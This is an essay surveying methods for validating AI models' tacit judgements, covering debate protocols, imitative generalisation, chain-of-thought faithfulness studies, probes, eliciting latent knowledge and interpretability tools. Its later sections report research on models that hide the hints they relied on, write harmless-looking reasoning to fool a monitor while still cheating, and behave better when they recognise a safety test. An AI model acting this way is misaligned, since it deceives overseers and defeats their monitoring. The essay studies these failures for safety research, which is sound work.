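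The neonatal nurses whom Klein's school studied would have had the same difficulty before interviews drew out their cues. Suppose a nurse is sure a baby is seriously ill, and an opponent goes through the baby's signs one by one, arguing that each is probably normal. The nurse knows the conclusion is wrong but cannot say which step is mistaken. People with good tacit judgement are often in this position, and they lose under the usual rules of debate.

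Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a large argument only if they could find its flaws by looking in random places. This requires the argument to be fairly small, or robust enough that it fails only when it contains many errors. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified with arguments of either sort. If the debaters have realistic computing power, debate can establish roughly what they could have proved by writing everything out. If there were enough computing power to check that many steps, it would be simpler to have both sides write out their whole case and run a checker over it.

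### Letting the honest side be unsure

One way to deal with obfuscation is to require the complete argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) presents rules under which an honest debater with realistic computing power can always beat a dishonest one with vastly more. In the software example, the coder would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism. This doesn't help with a judgement whose maker can't write out the reasons.

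Brown-Cohen and colleagues take a different approach in prover-estimator debate. They give the second debater the job of stating probabilities, so that it no longer has to find the flaw. The debate runs as follows:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability for the answer.
2. The prover splits the question into subclaims, and the estimator gives probabilities for those, including how they depend on one another.
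3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. The prover splits that subclaim in turn, and the estimator gives probabilities for the new pieces. If these imply that the earlier probability was wrong in the direction the prover named, the prover gains and the estimator loses. If they imply the opposite, the prover loses.
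5. The stakes rise with each round. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of the estimator's new probabilities.

Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims that must all be true for the conclusion to hold. One is false, but neither side knows which. The estimator can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Every subclaim then has a 90% probability of being true, while the conclusion has a probability of zero. The honest debater wanted to say the same thing about RSA-2048, and saying it is now a good strategy. The prover's reward is proportional to the estimator's error, so to gain much the prover would have to pick the false subclaim, for which 90% is badly wrong. Since it doesn't know which one that is, it can only pick at random, and it will probably choose a true subclaim, for which the estimator is off by only ten percentage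 points and the reward is small.

A dishonest estimator can do the same to an honest prover. If all ten subclaims are true, the estimator can still report that exactly one is false. Its probability for each subclaim is again off by only ten points, but its report implies that a true conclusion is certainly false. The protocol cannot distinguish true arguments of this kind from false ones, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose to have it reject both.

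An honest prover needs a stable argument to avoid rejection. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number, ρ. Suppose each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, and the changes are combined in the most damaging way. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then changes with probability at most ρ times ε. For example, a conclusion might require ten subclaims to all be true. If someone picks one at random and makes it false, each subclaim changes with probability 1/10 but the conclusion always changes, so ρ is 10, the highest value possible with ten subclaims.

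Their example of a stable argument is the claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, someone would have to discredit a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. Each favourable study then has a one in four chance of being discredited, and the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

Stability also determines how many debates training needs before it gets a useful signal. That number grows roughly as ρ raised to the power of the number of levels in the argument. With six levels, it is about a million if ρ is 10 and about 4,000 if ρ is 4.

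The prover must also be able to answer every subclaim correctly. If both conditions hold, an honest prover can secure a minimum reward against any estimator. For any dishonest prover, some estimator can keep the prover's average gain low without vastly more computing power, whether or not the argument is stable. The current version of the paper, from July 2026, corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. The error came from the definition of stability.

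These guarantees are limited even in theory. They hold on average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about any particular one. The estimator must have access to the same learned heuristics as the prover, and Irving expects that a much stronger prover could find arguments the estimator can't defend against. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per step, so in practice that number has to be small. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists by describing a procedure nobody could run, because each step requires the true answers. Training would have to produce the estimator some other way.

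### Would a tacit judgement pass?

Some tacit judgements might do well in prover-estimator debate. Once the interviews had produced a list of cues, a nurse could have defended a judgement by pointing to several of them. If no single cue is decisive, the argument is more like one based on the majority of studies than a chain of ten links. Recognition that draws on many weak signs may therefore suit this protocol better than ordinary debate, in which the nurse would have had to find the flaw in the opponent's case.

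But a prover can only use signs that it can put into words. It must also know the answer to each subclaim, which AlphaGo's network would not, and people must be able to judge the smallest subclaims. Stability is easier to get when the signs are independent, but a judge may be unable to confirm that they are. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* describes this problem more formally.

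Jacob Pfau, another researcher at the AI Security Institute, suggests a test in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. Two debaters argue over whether a certain textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X, and they can see the textbook's proof but the judge can't. A dishonest debater can offer a different, valid proof. The honest one would then have to argue that the textbook's proof is the natural or clear one, which is a matter of mathematical taste. Pfau is unsure what independent evidence for that would look like. He intends such questions as a stand-in for research advice, such as which experiment to run next.

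Barnes praised the mathematics but doesn't think the protocol solves the examples in her original post with Christiano. She gives translation as a case that seems to lack a compact and stable argument. A model might learn to translate a language well from large amounts of untranslated text, but it would be hard to argue for any one translation to a judge who doesn't know the language. She thinks such cases may turn out to be rare. She also says it's possible that the honest debaters in her experiments used poor tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Irving agreed with her that the new protocol should not much change anyone's view of how serious a problem obfuscation is.

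The check therefore rejects good tacit judgements that lack a stable argument, along with bad ones. This is the safer way to err, since a false rejection usually does less harm than a false approval. But someone who sees a judgement rejected learns only that the system couldn't support it in the required form.

Whether AI systems can learn to play this game is a separate question. UK AISI has sketched an argument for the safety of an AI research assistant that relies on prover-estimator debate. It acknowledges that training could take a long time, partly because knowledge acquired through heuristics may be hard to turn into deductive arguments.

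In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train both players, the prover and the estimator, on questions about long reading passages. Both players were small language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, and a stronger model was the final judge. Neither player learned much. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's behaviour barely changed. In one transcript from a 3-billion-parameter model, the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, although it could read the passage.

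Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what this kind of training can achieve, and say that scale alone does not explain it. Their evidence about scale is thin, because the provers often produced subclaims barely relevant to the claim they were meant to support, and an 8-billion-parameter model is very small by 2026 standards. They also did not test arguments with deliberately hidden flaws. The experiment shows that incentives that are good in theory are not enough to make training work, but it leaves open how a capable model would do and whether the protocol stops obfuscation.

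### The judgement at the bottom

All of these methods end with a person judging some small claim. Bowkis and colleagues point out that if the original question is fuzzy, some of these claims will be too. For example, estimating whether the next AI system is scheming might include deciding how relevant an experiment on a model organism (a model deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study it) is. However far that subtask is split, it can't be settled just by looking something up. If the judge gets it wrong, any safety assessment that relies on the experiment could be invalid.

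Debate, amplification and similar proposals assume that every branch ends in a question that one person can judge clearly and correctly, such as which version of a library was running in the software example. Bowkis and colleagues expect that on hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, experts will still disagree about some subtasks. They also say that existing protocols have no good way to combine answers whose uncertainties are correlated.

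Decomposition still helps as long as people can judge each subtask more accurately than the original question. How often this is true in alignment research is an open question, but there is reason to expect it at least sometimes. Auditors are better at judging hard figures than signs of fraud, so splitting an audit into parts would at least show which conclusions depend on their ability to spot fraud.

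Judges' errors matter most when they all go in the same direction. A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what would happen if judges always rated unpleasant claims as improbable. The prover writes the subclaims, so it could phrase them to exploit that bias. Irving replied that such a bias may corrupt even the full argument, where every branch is followed to the end and debate takes no shortcuts. He is particularly concerned about safety research, because people like to be optimistic that a new safety scheme will work.

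### Ramanujan and universality

The methods so far ask whether a person can check a conclusion once somebody has found it. Christiano set a more ambitious goal for amplification and debate, which was that they should know everything the AI system knows. In *Towards formalizing universality*, he calls a question-answering system ascription universal if, roughly, an observer would always trust it over any computation that is only a little simpler than itself. Suppose that the system estimates some quantity at 15 and the computation's behaviour implies an estimate of 20. An observer who knows both should expect about 15. In his notation, if 𝔼 stands for the observer's expectations and 𝔼¹ and 𝔼² for those of the system and the computation, then for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two,

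𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)].

The word "ascription" is there because the computation may not express its beliefs in words. If a chess program makes a move, an observer can assume it is trying to win and work out what it must believe about the position. The system has to do at least as well as any beliefs an observer could reasonably ascribe to the program this way.

Universality is demanding because it covers tacit knowledge. Christiano imagines a computation that searches through many simple programs, finds one that labels a set of photographs correctly, and runs it on a new photograph. People have some reason to believe the new label because the program has worked so far, even if nobody understands it. A universal system has to understand everything the program's heuristics imply about the photograph.

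Christiano shows how this could work in an easy case. Suppose the program makes short deductions from learned rules, such as that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. The people in HCH can follow the same deductions on past cases and see that the rules predicted them well. By Bayesian reasoning, this gives them evidence for the rules, which they can then apply to new cases. A pattern learned from data becomes a premise in an explicit argument, supported by that data. But somebody first has to extract the rule from the program and state it. Christiano doubts that any of the practical systems he lists would be universal without further mechanisms.

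Ramanujan is a natural counterexample to the claim that HCH is universal. If HCH is universal, it should outdo an AI theorem prover that reasons as he did, even though no mathematician since has worked in quite his way. Mathematicians could verify most of his formulas by explicit steps, but it doesn't follow that a large team of people taking explicit steps could have come up with them, or could have shared his sense of which unproved formulas were likely to be true.

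The legend of his sudden flashes of insight is probably exaggerated. In one famous story, a friend read him a puzzle about a street with houses numbered 1 to n, where the numbers on one side of a certain house add up to the same total as those on the other. Ramanujan answered immediately with a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on) that covered every solution. He said that he had known what form the answer would take as soon as he heard the problem. If the house is number x, the condition becomes x² = n(n + 1)/2, which can be rearranged as

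(2n + 1)² − 8x² = 1.

This is a case of Pell's equation, which mathematicians have long solved with continued fractions. An experienced number theorist could plausibly see the connection within a minute.

In another story, Ramanujan's colleague G. H. Hardy visited him in hospital after taking a taxi numbered 1729. Ramanujan remarked that 1729 was the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in two different ways. He had recorded this in a notebook before he came to Cambridge. Bruce Berndt, the mathematician who proved the 3,542 theorems in those early notebooks, is convinced that Ramanujan worked out every step.

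These facts make Ramanujan less mysterious, but his kind of recognition is still tacit. Someone who recognises Pell's equation at once after thousands of hours with such problems is doing what Klein's fire commanders do, even if the person can reconstruct the steps afterwards. The story suggests that such a reconstruction is often possible when a field has good concepts for it, as number theory does.

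The effort required is a further difficulty. Christiano wants a universal system to be only slightly more powerful than the computation it has to match. But to outdo an AI Ramanujan, HCH might first have to work out how the AI's opaque algorithms function, which could take far more effort than running them. It might even need a new theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Treating any computation as suspect if people can't understand it with limited effort would take less work, but as in prover-estimator debate, it would mean rejecting some good judgements.

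### Writing down what the model learned

Barnes and Christiano similarly concluded from their experiments that if arguments can't convey everything a model has learned, people need some other way to trust what it learned from the data. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, which Barnes wrote from joint work with Christiano at OpenAI, describes one way, which is to try to find out what people would conclude if they had learned from all the model's training data.

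Her example is naming dog breeds from photographs. The labellers know about dogs but not about the breeds. They have one set of photographs with correct labels, in which every husky happens to be standing on snow, and another set without labels, in which some huskies are on grass. A network trained on the first set may learn to answer "husky" whenever the bottom half of a picture has a lot of white pixels. This shortcut will fail for huskies on grass. The labelled photographs can't reveal the mistake, because the shortcut fits them as well as the correct rule does.

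People would find the shortcut absurd if they saw it written down. Imitative generalisation makes use of this by searching for a set of written instructions, z, with the highest score on

log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z).

P(z) is the probability a person would assign to the instructions z before seeing any labels, so it measures how sensible they seem. P(y | x, z) is the probability a person following the instructions would assign to the correct label y for photograph x, and the sum runs over all the labelled photographs. "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf" and "a husky is a picture with a white lower half" do equally well on the sum, but the first scores higher overall because a person would find it far more plausible.

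People would take too long to score every candidate, so developers would train models to predict the scores from people's comparisons between pairs of candidates. Once the search has found the best instructions, people use them to label a sample of the new photographs, and a final model learns to imitate their labelling. The husky on grass gets the right label because a person has read the description and looked at the dog. Every model only imitates people on the same kind of material it saw in training, so no network has to extend a pattern from snowy pictures to grassy ones.

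Imitative generalisation is a more direct approach to tacit judgement than debate. It aims to draw out the general knowledge behind a system's answers, in a form that people can assess and then use themselves, rather than having the system defend one answer. But it is much less developed than debate, and Barnes calls it more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

Its main obstacle is that z may be impossible to express in words. Even for dogs, showing someone a few pictures is probably easier than explaining how to recognise a breed. People who look for listed features may do worse than people who rely on unconscious pattern recognition, as the dermatologists did when they had to read a list before seeing the photograph. Diagrams would help with dogs because human vision is already very good, but it is much less clear what instructions would let a person predict how a protein folds.

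Length is also a problem, because a text z that contained everything a vision model has learned about images would be enormous. To label one photograph, a person might need only the passages about similar dogs, which amplification or debate could help to find. But to judge whether z as a whole is plausible, the person would have to consider all of it. A bad rule about huskies might go unnoticed in a part that nobody read, much like the false step in an obfuscated argument.

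Barnes instead proposes letting z be a neural network with notes attached. A note might record that neuron 327 responds to dogs' ears, or that the final neuron indicates a husky. People would then need to see that the network had detected ears, but not know how it did so. Barnes compares this to helping a blind person label the photographs. With text alone, they would have to work through each picture pixel by pixel, but labelled detectors for floppy ears, tails and fluffy coats would make the task manageable.

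But the notes would have to be true. A note that called the snow detector a husky detector would fit the labelled photographs perfectly. Barnes hopes people would catch the mistake by looking at the connections, since a husky detector that responds to snow and takes no input from ears, tail or coat is implausible. That depends on whether anyone can describe what the parts of a network do accurately enough for people to use its knowledge and notice when a description is wrong.

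## Can the missing reasons be recovered from the model?

The most direct way to find out why a model gave an answer is to ask it, or to read the chain of thought it wrote before answering. Many researchers treat the chain of thought as a record of how the model works. For *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 1,000 papers on chains of thought. About 22% of the papers contained a method or a safety argument that would fail if the chain of thought misrepresented the model's reasoning. Among papers on medical AI, 14 out of 35 did.

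A reader who can check the argument in a model's chain of thought doesn't need it to be a faithful record of how the model reached its judgement. But a tacit judgement usually comes without such an argument, so the reader has to use the chain of thought as evidence of how the model reached it. A doctor might want to know whether a model called a scan cancerous because of the tissue or because of a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on every image. The chain of thought helps with that only if it is faithful.

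### Planting a hint

Researchers don't know a model's real reasons for an answer, so they test whether its chain of thought is faithful by supplying a reason themselves. They ask the model a question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint very probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. The score is the share of switched answers whose chain of thought does so.

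Some switches could still be lucky guesses or corrections of earlier mistakes. *CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, reduces this risk by hinting at wrong answers and using only questions that the model answers correctly without help. It also uses open-ended questions, where a model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer.

In an early experiment of this kind, Turpin and colleagues (2023) arranged the options in a prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter. Barez and colleagues recount that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern. When it led to a wrong answer, the models wrote detailed arguments for that answer and never mentioned the pattern. Their accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

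In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested newer reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports two further findings from Chen and colleagues' work. Unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones, so detail in a chain of thought is not evidence that it is faithful. When training rewarded models for using hints, the models used them more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

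Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose internal settings anyone can download. He used 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint, and the models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 cases. They acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates ranging from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. Larger models were not noticeably more faithful than smaller ones.

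These percentages depend heavily on how researchers phrase the hints and what they count as an acknowledgement. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice Chen and colleagues'. He thinks the difference probably comes from his more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement, and possible updates to the model. His own results also changed with the classifier. The 69.7% came from a language model that judged whether the chain of thought relied on the hint. A procedure that first searched for telltale phrases, and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of models, gave 82.6%. For hints about a professor's opinion, the two methods gave 53.9% and 97.3% respectively. A search for phrases counts any mention of the professor, even if the text then presents the answer as the model's own conclusion.

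How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its type. They did so in 79.4% of cases when the hint was a supposed leak of the answer key, but in only 35.5% when it was a claim that they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. In a study of logic puzzles that Young cites, Cornish and Rogers found that DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that holds more widely, models may be least likely to report their reasons when their answers are right.

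Users often see only the final answer, which contains less information than the chain of thought. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought from Young's models mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of their final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for it on ordinary test questions. One sign is a model giving the same answer to two opposite questions, with different reasoning for each. Another is a silent correction, where the model makes a mistake in its working, then carries on as if it hadn't. Barez and colleagues describe a model that calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in the next step without comment. Following the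 written steps would give the wrong answer, so the model must have done some of the work outside those steps.

### Is an omission unfaithful?

Barez and colleagues set three conditions for a faithful explanation and recommend a fourth. Each stated step must matter to the answer, so that replacing it with its opposite would make a difference. The answer must depend on the stated steps and not on some unstated motive. The explanation must include every critical cause. Ideally, the steps should also be sound by the normal standards of reasoning, but this isn't strictly required, because a faithful account of bad reasoning will contain bad reasoning.

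Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test mostly measures completeness. A model carries out a huge number of operations in parallel, and any account of them in sentences has to leave most of them out. A chain of thought that omits the hint may still describe other things that influenced the answer. They took chains of thought that had failed the hint test and put them through two other tests:

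- They replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the text had contributed to it. This happened in more than 20% of cases in many of their experiments, and in up to 60%.
- They altered the model so that it unlearned one reasoning step, then checked whether its answer changed. For one of the three models, at least half of the chains of thought they could test contained a step that mattered.

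They also sampled 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one response in a batch would mention the hint. In batches of 16 with a hint from a professor, the chance was close to 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. When the hint was hidden in metadata or marked with black squares, sampling more responses made little difference.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving something out is different from inventing a false story, and that a chain of thought may influence an answer without mentioning the hint. But if each response has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one response in a batch of 16 will mention it about 90% of the time, while a user, who normally reads only one response, will miss it seven times out of eight. Omissions also matter more for validating a judgement than for deciding whether a text is faithful in general. A long,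 accurate description of the tissue in a scan is little help if it leaves out the scanner mark that decided the answer.

### When a model needs to write things down

*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, argues that critics judge the chain of thought by the wrong standard. It suggests treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad that the model uses for tasks that need memory or planning. Somebody who wants to catch a model planning sabotage needs the scratchpad to contain enough to reveal the plan, not a full account of the model's thinking. The scratchpad probably will contain enough if the plan is too complicated for the model to make without it.

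METR tested this with maths problems that the models could not solve on their own, each accompanied by a clue to the answer, so a model that got the problem right must have used the clue. The clues in earlier experiments were so simple that a model could understand them without writing anything. METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty and measured how much probability each model gave to a clue's correct solution when it had to answer immediately. One of the harder clues gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002.

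METR then looked at 21,272 responses in which the model needed a chain of thought to make sense of the clue. It found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its main steps nor mentioned the clue. METR's definition of faithfulness was looser than the one Chen and colleagues used. A model could pass by showing the clue's arithmetic, even if it gave a false source for the numbers. When METR required models to admit using the clue, they did so unreliably, even when the clue was complex.

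In another test, METR gave a second model the problem, the chain of thought and the answer, but not the clue, and asked it to judge whether the first model had used one. It detected 99.3% of the cases where the first model had, and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the solutions that had not used a clue. It still detected about 99% when the clue was so simple that the first model did not need to write about it.

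These results are impressive, with two qualifications. METR had to use an unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues reliably, and it notes that the prompt may also have made them mention the clues more often. The detector also had an advantage that it would lack with most tacit judgements. An honest solution to a hard maths problem takes many written steps, so a correct answer without them is suspicious. Nobody expects a derivation when a model judges one research proposal more promising than another. If the model based that judgement on the authors' reputations, its chain of thought might look the same as if it had recognised a good idea.

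A tacit judgement is more like METR's simplest clues, which the model can take in without writing anything. To validate such a judgement from the text, researchers would have to show that a monitor can detect the relevant shortcuts at a known rate on that kind of question, and that answers are more often right when it detects none. METR did something like the first for maths problems, where it knew which responses had used a clue, but it was not trying to do the second.

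Research from 2026 suggests that some chains of thought have little to do with how the model reaches its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Boppana and colleagues, who found that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer and call such reasoning "performative". It also cites earlier evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, which supports METR's view. Both findings can be true if models use their written reasoning to solve hard problems but not easy ones. Barez and colleagues still list predicting whether a model will use its written reasoning on a given question as an open problem.

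Developers can also make a chain of thought less informative without meaning to. Barez and colleagues describe work in which Baker and colleagues rewarded models partly for chains of thought that looked harmless to a monitor. The models learned to write harmless-looking text while continuing to cheat. Monitorability also varies between models. In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged reduced monitorability in its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

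Lotz and Wenzel (2026) say in *Research with AI Agents* that the reasoning records of AI agents are usually too long for people to review. A person would therefore have to rely on another model to read them, and that model's verdict may itself be a tacit judgement.

### Reasoning that leaves no text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it runs the text so far through a fixed series of layers, a process called a forward pass. Someone who reads only the output can't see anything that happens within a forward pass.

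A single pass can contain several steps of reasoning. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it completed them with "Austin". The model could have memorised the connection between Dallas and Austin, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. The researchers found internal activity that seemed to represent Texas. When they replaced it with the activity that represented California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step, although they also found an active shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

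The same model also planned ahead when it wrote rhyming couplets, though a reader would see only the finished lines. Before it began the second line, its internal activity represented words that could end that line, such as "rabbit", and changing that activity changed the ending.

The model processes information along several routes at once, which makes its reasons even harder to put into words. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model finding the square root of 144 may simultaneously recognise 12 × 12 as a familiar fact, carry out a calculation, and match the question to similar ones from training. If researchers delete the step "144 = 12 × 12" from its chain of thought, it still answers 12, because another route can take over. A step-by-step account can follow one of these routes, but calling that route the reason for the answer is misleading. Most of the evidence for this parallel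 processing comes from smaller models, so it is less certain how well it describes the largest ones.

A model may benefit from writing out its reasoning without using what the words mean. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which Pfau and colleagues trained models to write strings of dots before answering. The dots helped the models solve some problems they had previously failed, presumably because each extra token gave them another forward pass for computation. If longer reasoning improves a model's answers, that is therefore weak evidence that the model used the meaning of what it wrote.

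*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao et al., 2024) describes a model that can reason without turning each step into a token. It feeds the list of numbers from the end of one forward pass directly into the next. The list can hold more information than a single word and may represent several possible next steps at once. But these steps leave no text to read, so anyone who wants to know how the model got from the question to the answer must examine the numbers.

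### How a model adds 36 and 59

If a model's written reasoning can't be trusted or doesn't exist, researchers can look at the internal activity that produced the answer. Lindsey and colleagues did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60, and another worked out the last digit from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. But when asked how it had found the answer, the model described the usual school method of adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1.

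The school method is a false account of what the model did, but it is an excellent reason to believe the answer because anyone can check it. The description of the two pathways is more accurate, but it doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to believe that the answer is 95, because a faulty model might also have one pathway for rough size and another for last digits.

To validate the model's answers using this description, researchers would have to show that the mechanism gives correct answers, which they could probably do for addition. Different numbers that end in the same digit are at least 10 apart, so if the last digit is right and the estimate is off by less than 5, only one answer is possible. Researchers could check the second pathway on all 100 pairs of final digits, measure the error in the first pathway's estimates, and confirm that nothing else in the model overrides the two pathways.

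Doing this for a judgement about a tumour would be much harder, because there is no rule of arithmetic to compare the mechanism with. Researchers would need to find which features of the scan the network responds to, then obtain medical evidence that those features indicate cancer. If the network uses a sign that doctors have never noticed, researchers would have to test that sign on patients whose diagnosis is known. The neonatal nurses' list of cues needed the same kind of confirmation.

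Current methods also recover only part of a mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues build a replacement for a model from 30 million simpler components, called features, which often represent recognisable concepts. They trace how these features influence one another, then test the resulting hypothesis by suppressing or swapping features in the original model, as they did with Texas. They report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and say that even their successful explanations capture a small fraction of what the model does. The published examples are successes, so they are a poor guide to how often the method would explain a judgement that needs checking.

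### Probes and latent knowledge

A probe is a cheaper way to look inside. It is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from a model's internal activity. If h is the list of numbers that describes this activity at some layer, a typical probe calculates

p = σ(w · h + b),

where w and b are values learned from labelled examples and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes a typical procedure for telling real reasoning from justifications written to fit a known answer. The researchers record the activity at every layer once the model has finished writing, compress each record to 50 numbers, and train the probe on four-fifths of the examples before testing it on the rest. They rotate the fifths so that each serves once as the test, and compare the results with those from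 shuffled labels to see how well a probe could do by chance.

Probes can predict whether a model will rely on a planted hint before the model writes any reasoning. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites an experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin in which probes applied before the chain of thought began did as well as a language model that read the whole text. Probes applied after the chain of thought did better than the language model.

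A successful probe shows only that the information is present in the model's activity, and the model may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the answer changes, as Lindsey and colleagues did. Probes can also use shortcuts, just as the models they examine can. If a probe learns from scans from two hospitals, one of which treats most of the cancer patients, it may detect the hospital instead of the disease.

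*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, 2021) describes a deeper problem with the labels. It imagines an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief steals the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI has modelled the theft, so its internal activity represents that the diamond is gone, but anyone who watches the video would say it is still there.

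Suppose developers train a second system, called a reporter, to read the AI's internal activity and answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" They can train it only on cases where people know the answer. The resulting reporter might translate the information in the AI's internal activity, or it might predict what a person watching the video would believe and give that as its answer. Both kinds of reporter give the same answers in every training case, because people are right in those cases, so more training data of the same kind won't separate them. They disagree only when people are fooled, which is when the owners most need the truth.

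The problem is severe for judgements that people can't check. A probe for whether a research proposal is promising would probably have to be trained on reviewers' opinions. It might find the model's own assessment of the proposal or the model's prediction of what reviewers will like. If the reviewers share a mistake, a probe that finds the prediction will repeat the mistake with high confidence.

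A probe could validate a model's judgements only if it gave the right answer in cases where people had believed the wrong one until the truth came out, and only if it hadn't seen such cases in training. A probe that passed this test would in effect be a second judge with its own record. Its verdict would be useful, but people would trust it because of that record, and they still wouldn't know the model's reasons.

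### Words a model could say but doesn't

The vault story assumes that developers have no direct way to find out what a model could tell them. A newer method makes a start on this. Researchers at Anthropic looked for the parts of a model's internal activity that it is ready to put into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call their tool the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, they measure how a small change in activity there would affect the model's final layer at the same point in the text or any later one. They average this over a thousand sample texts:

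J_ℓ = 𝔼[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t.

Here h_ℓ,t is the activity at layer ℓ and position t. Averaging picks out activity that would tend to make the model say a certain word in many contexts, not just in the text at hand. Applying J_ℓ to the activity from a new text, and then applying the model's own procedure for turning activity into words, produces a ranked list of words. These words often appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. While one model counted to five, the list included "halfway" and later "done".

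Gurnee and colleagues compare this part of the model to the global workspace, a neuroscience theory in which the brain makes a small part of its activity available for speech and deliberate reasoning. When they suppressed it, the model could still write fluently, understand its input and make many automatic inferences, but it did poorly at more complex reasoning. They take no position on whether any of this involves experience.

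The lens can show a model's assessment before the model states it, or when the model never does. In the researchers' examples, it showed that a model had noticed a bug in some code, recognised what a protein does from its sequence, and suspected that search results contained hidden instructions. It also showed words such as "fake" when a model was undergoing a safety test. When the researchers removed the activity linked to those words, the model sometimes behaved worse, so some good behaviour in tests may depend on the model recognising them as tests.

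In these cases, the lens mostly reveals a conclusion. A biologist can learn from the word for a protein's function what the model has recognised, but not which parts of the sequence led to it or whether the model is right. Most of the model's features lie outside the workspace, and the pattern recognition that produced the word presumably does too. If so, the model recognises the function much like the people Polanyi described, who recognise a face without knowing how.

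The lens also finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, although Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions to longer phrases, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. A reading that shows no problem is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Before people could use the lens to validate judgements, researchers would have to test it on cases with known answers and show that particular readings go with right or wrong answers at a stable rate. They would also need to know how often a wrong answer produces no warning.

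### Teaching a concept without words

Perhaps a person can learn what a model has learned even if nobody can write it down. In a 2025 *PNAS* study, Schut and colleagues tried this with AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess by playing against itself. They looked for patterns in its internal activity that distinguished the sequences of moves it preferred from the weaker ones it had considered, and treated each pattern as a candidate chess concept.

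Many of these concepts would have been useless to a person, so the researchers filtered them. They kept a concept only if examples of it could teach a weaker version of the network to play more like the stronger one. They also compared AlphaZero's games with human games to find concepts missing from human play.

Four leading grandmasters then chose moves in positions that illustrated the concepts. Next they studied AlphaZero's choices in those positions, without a written explanation of the idea behind them. Finally they chose moves in new positions based on the same concepts. All four picked AlphaZero's move more often in the new positions than in the first ones.

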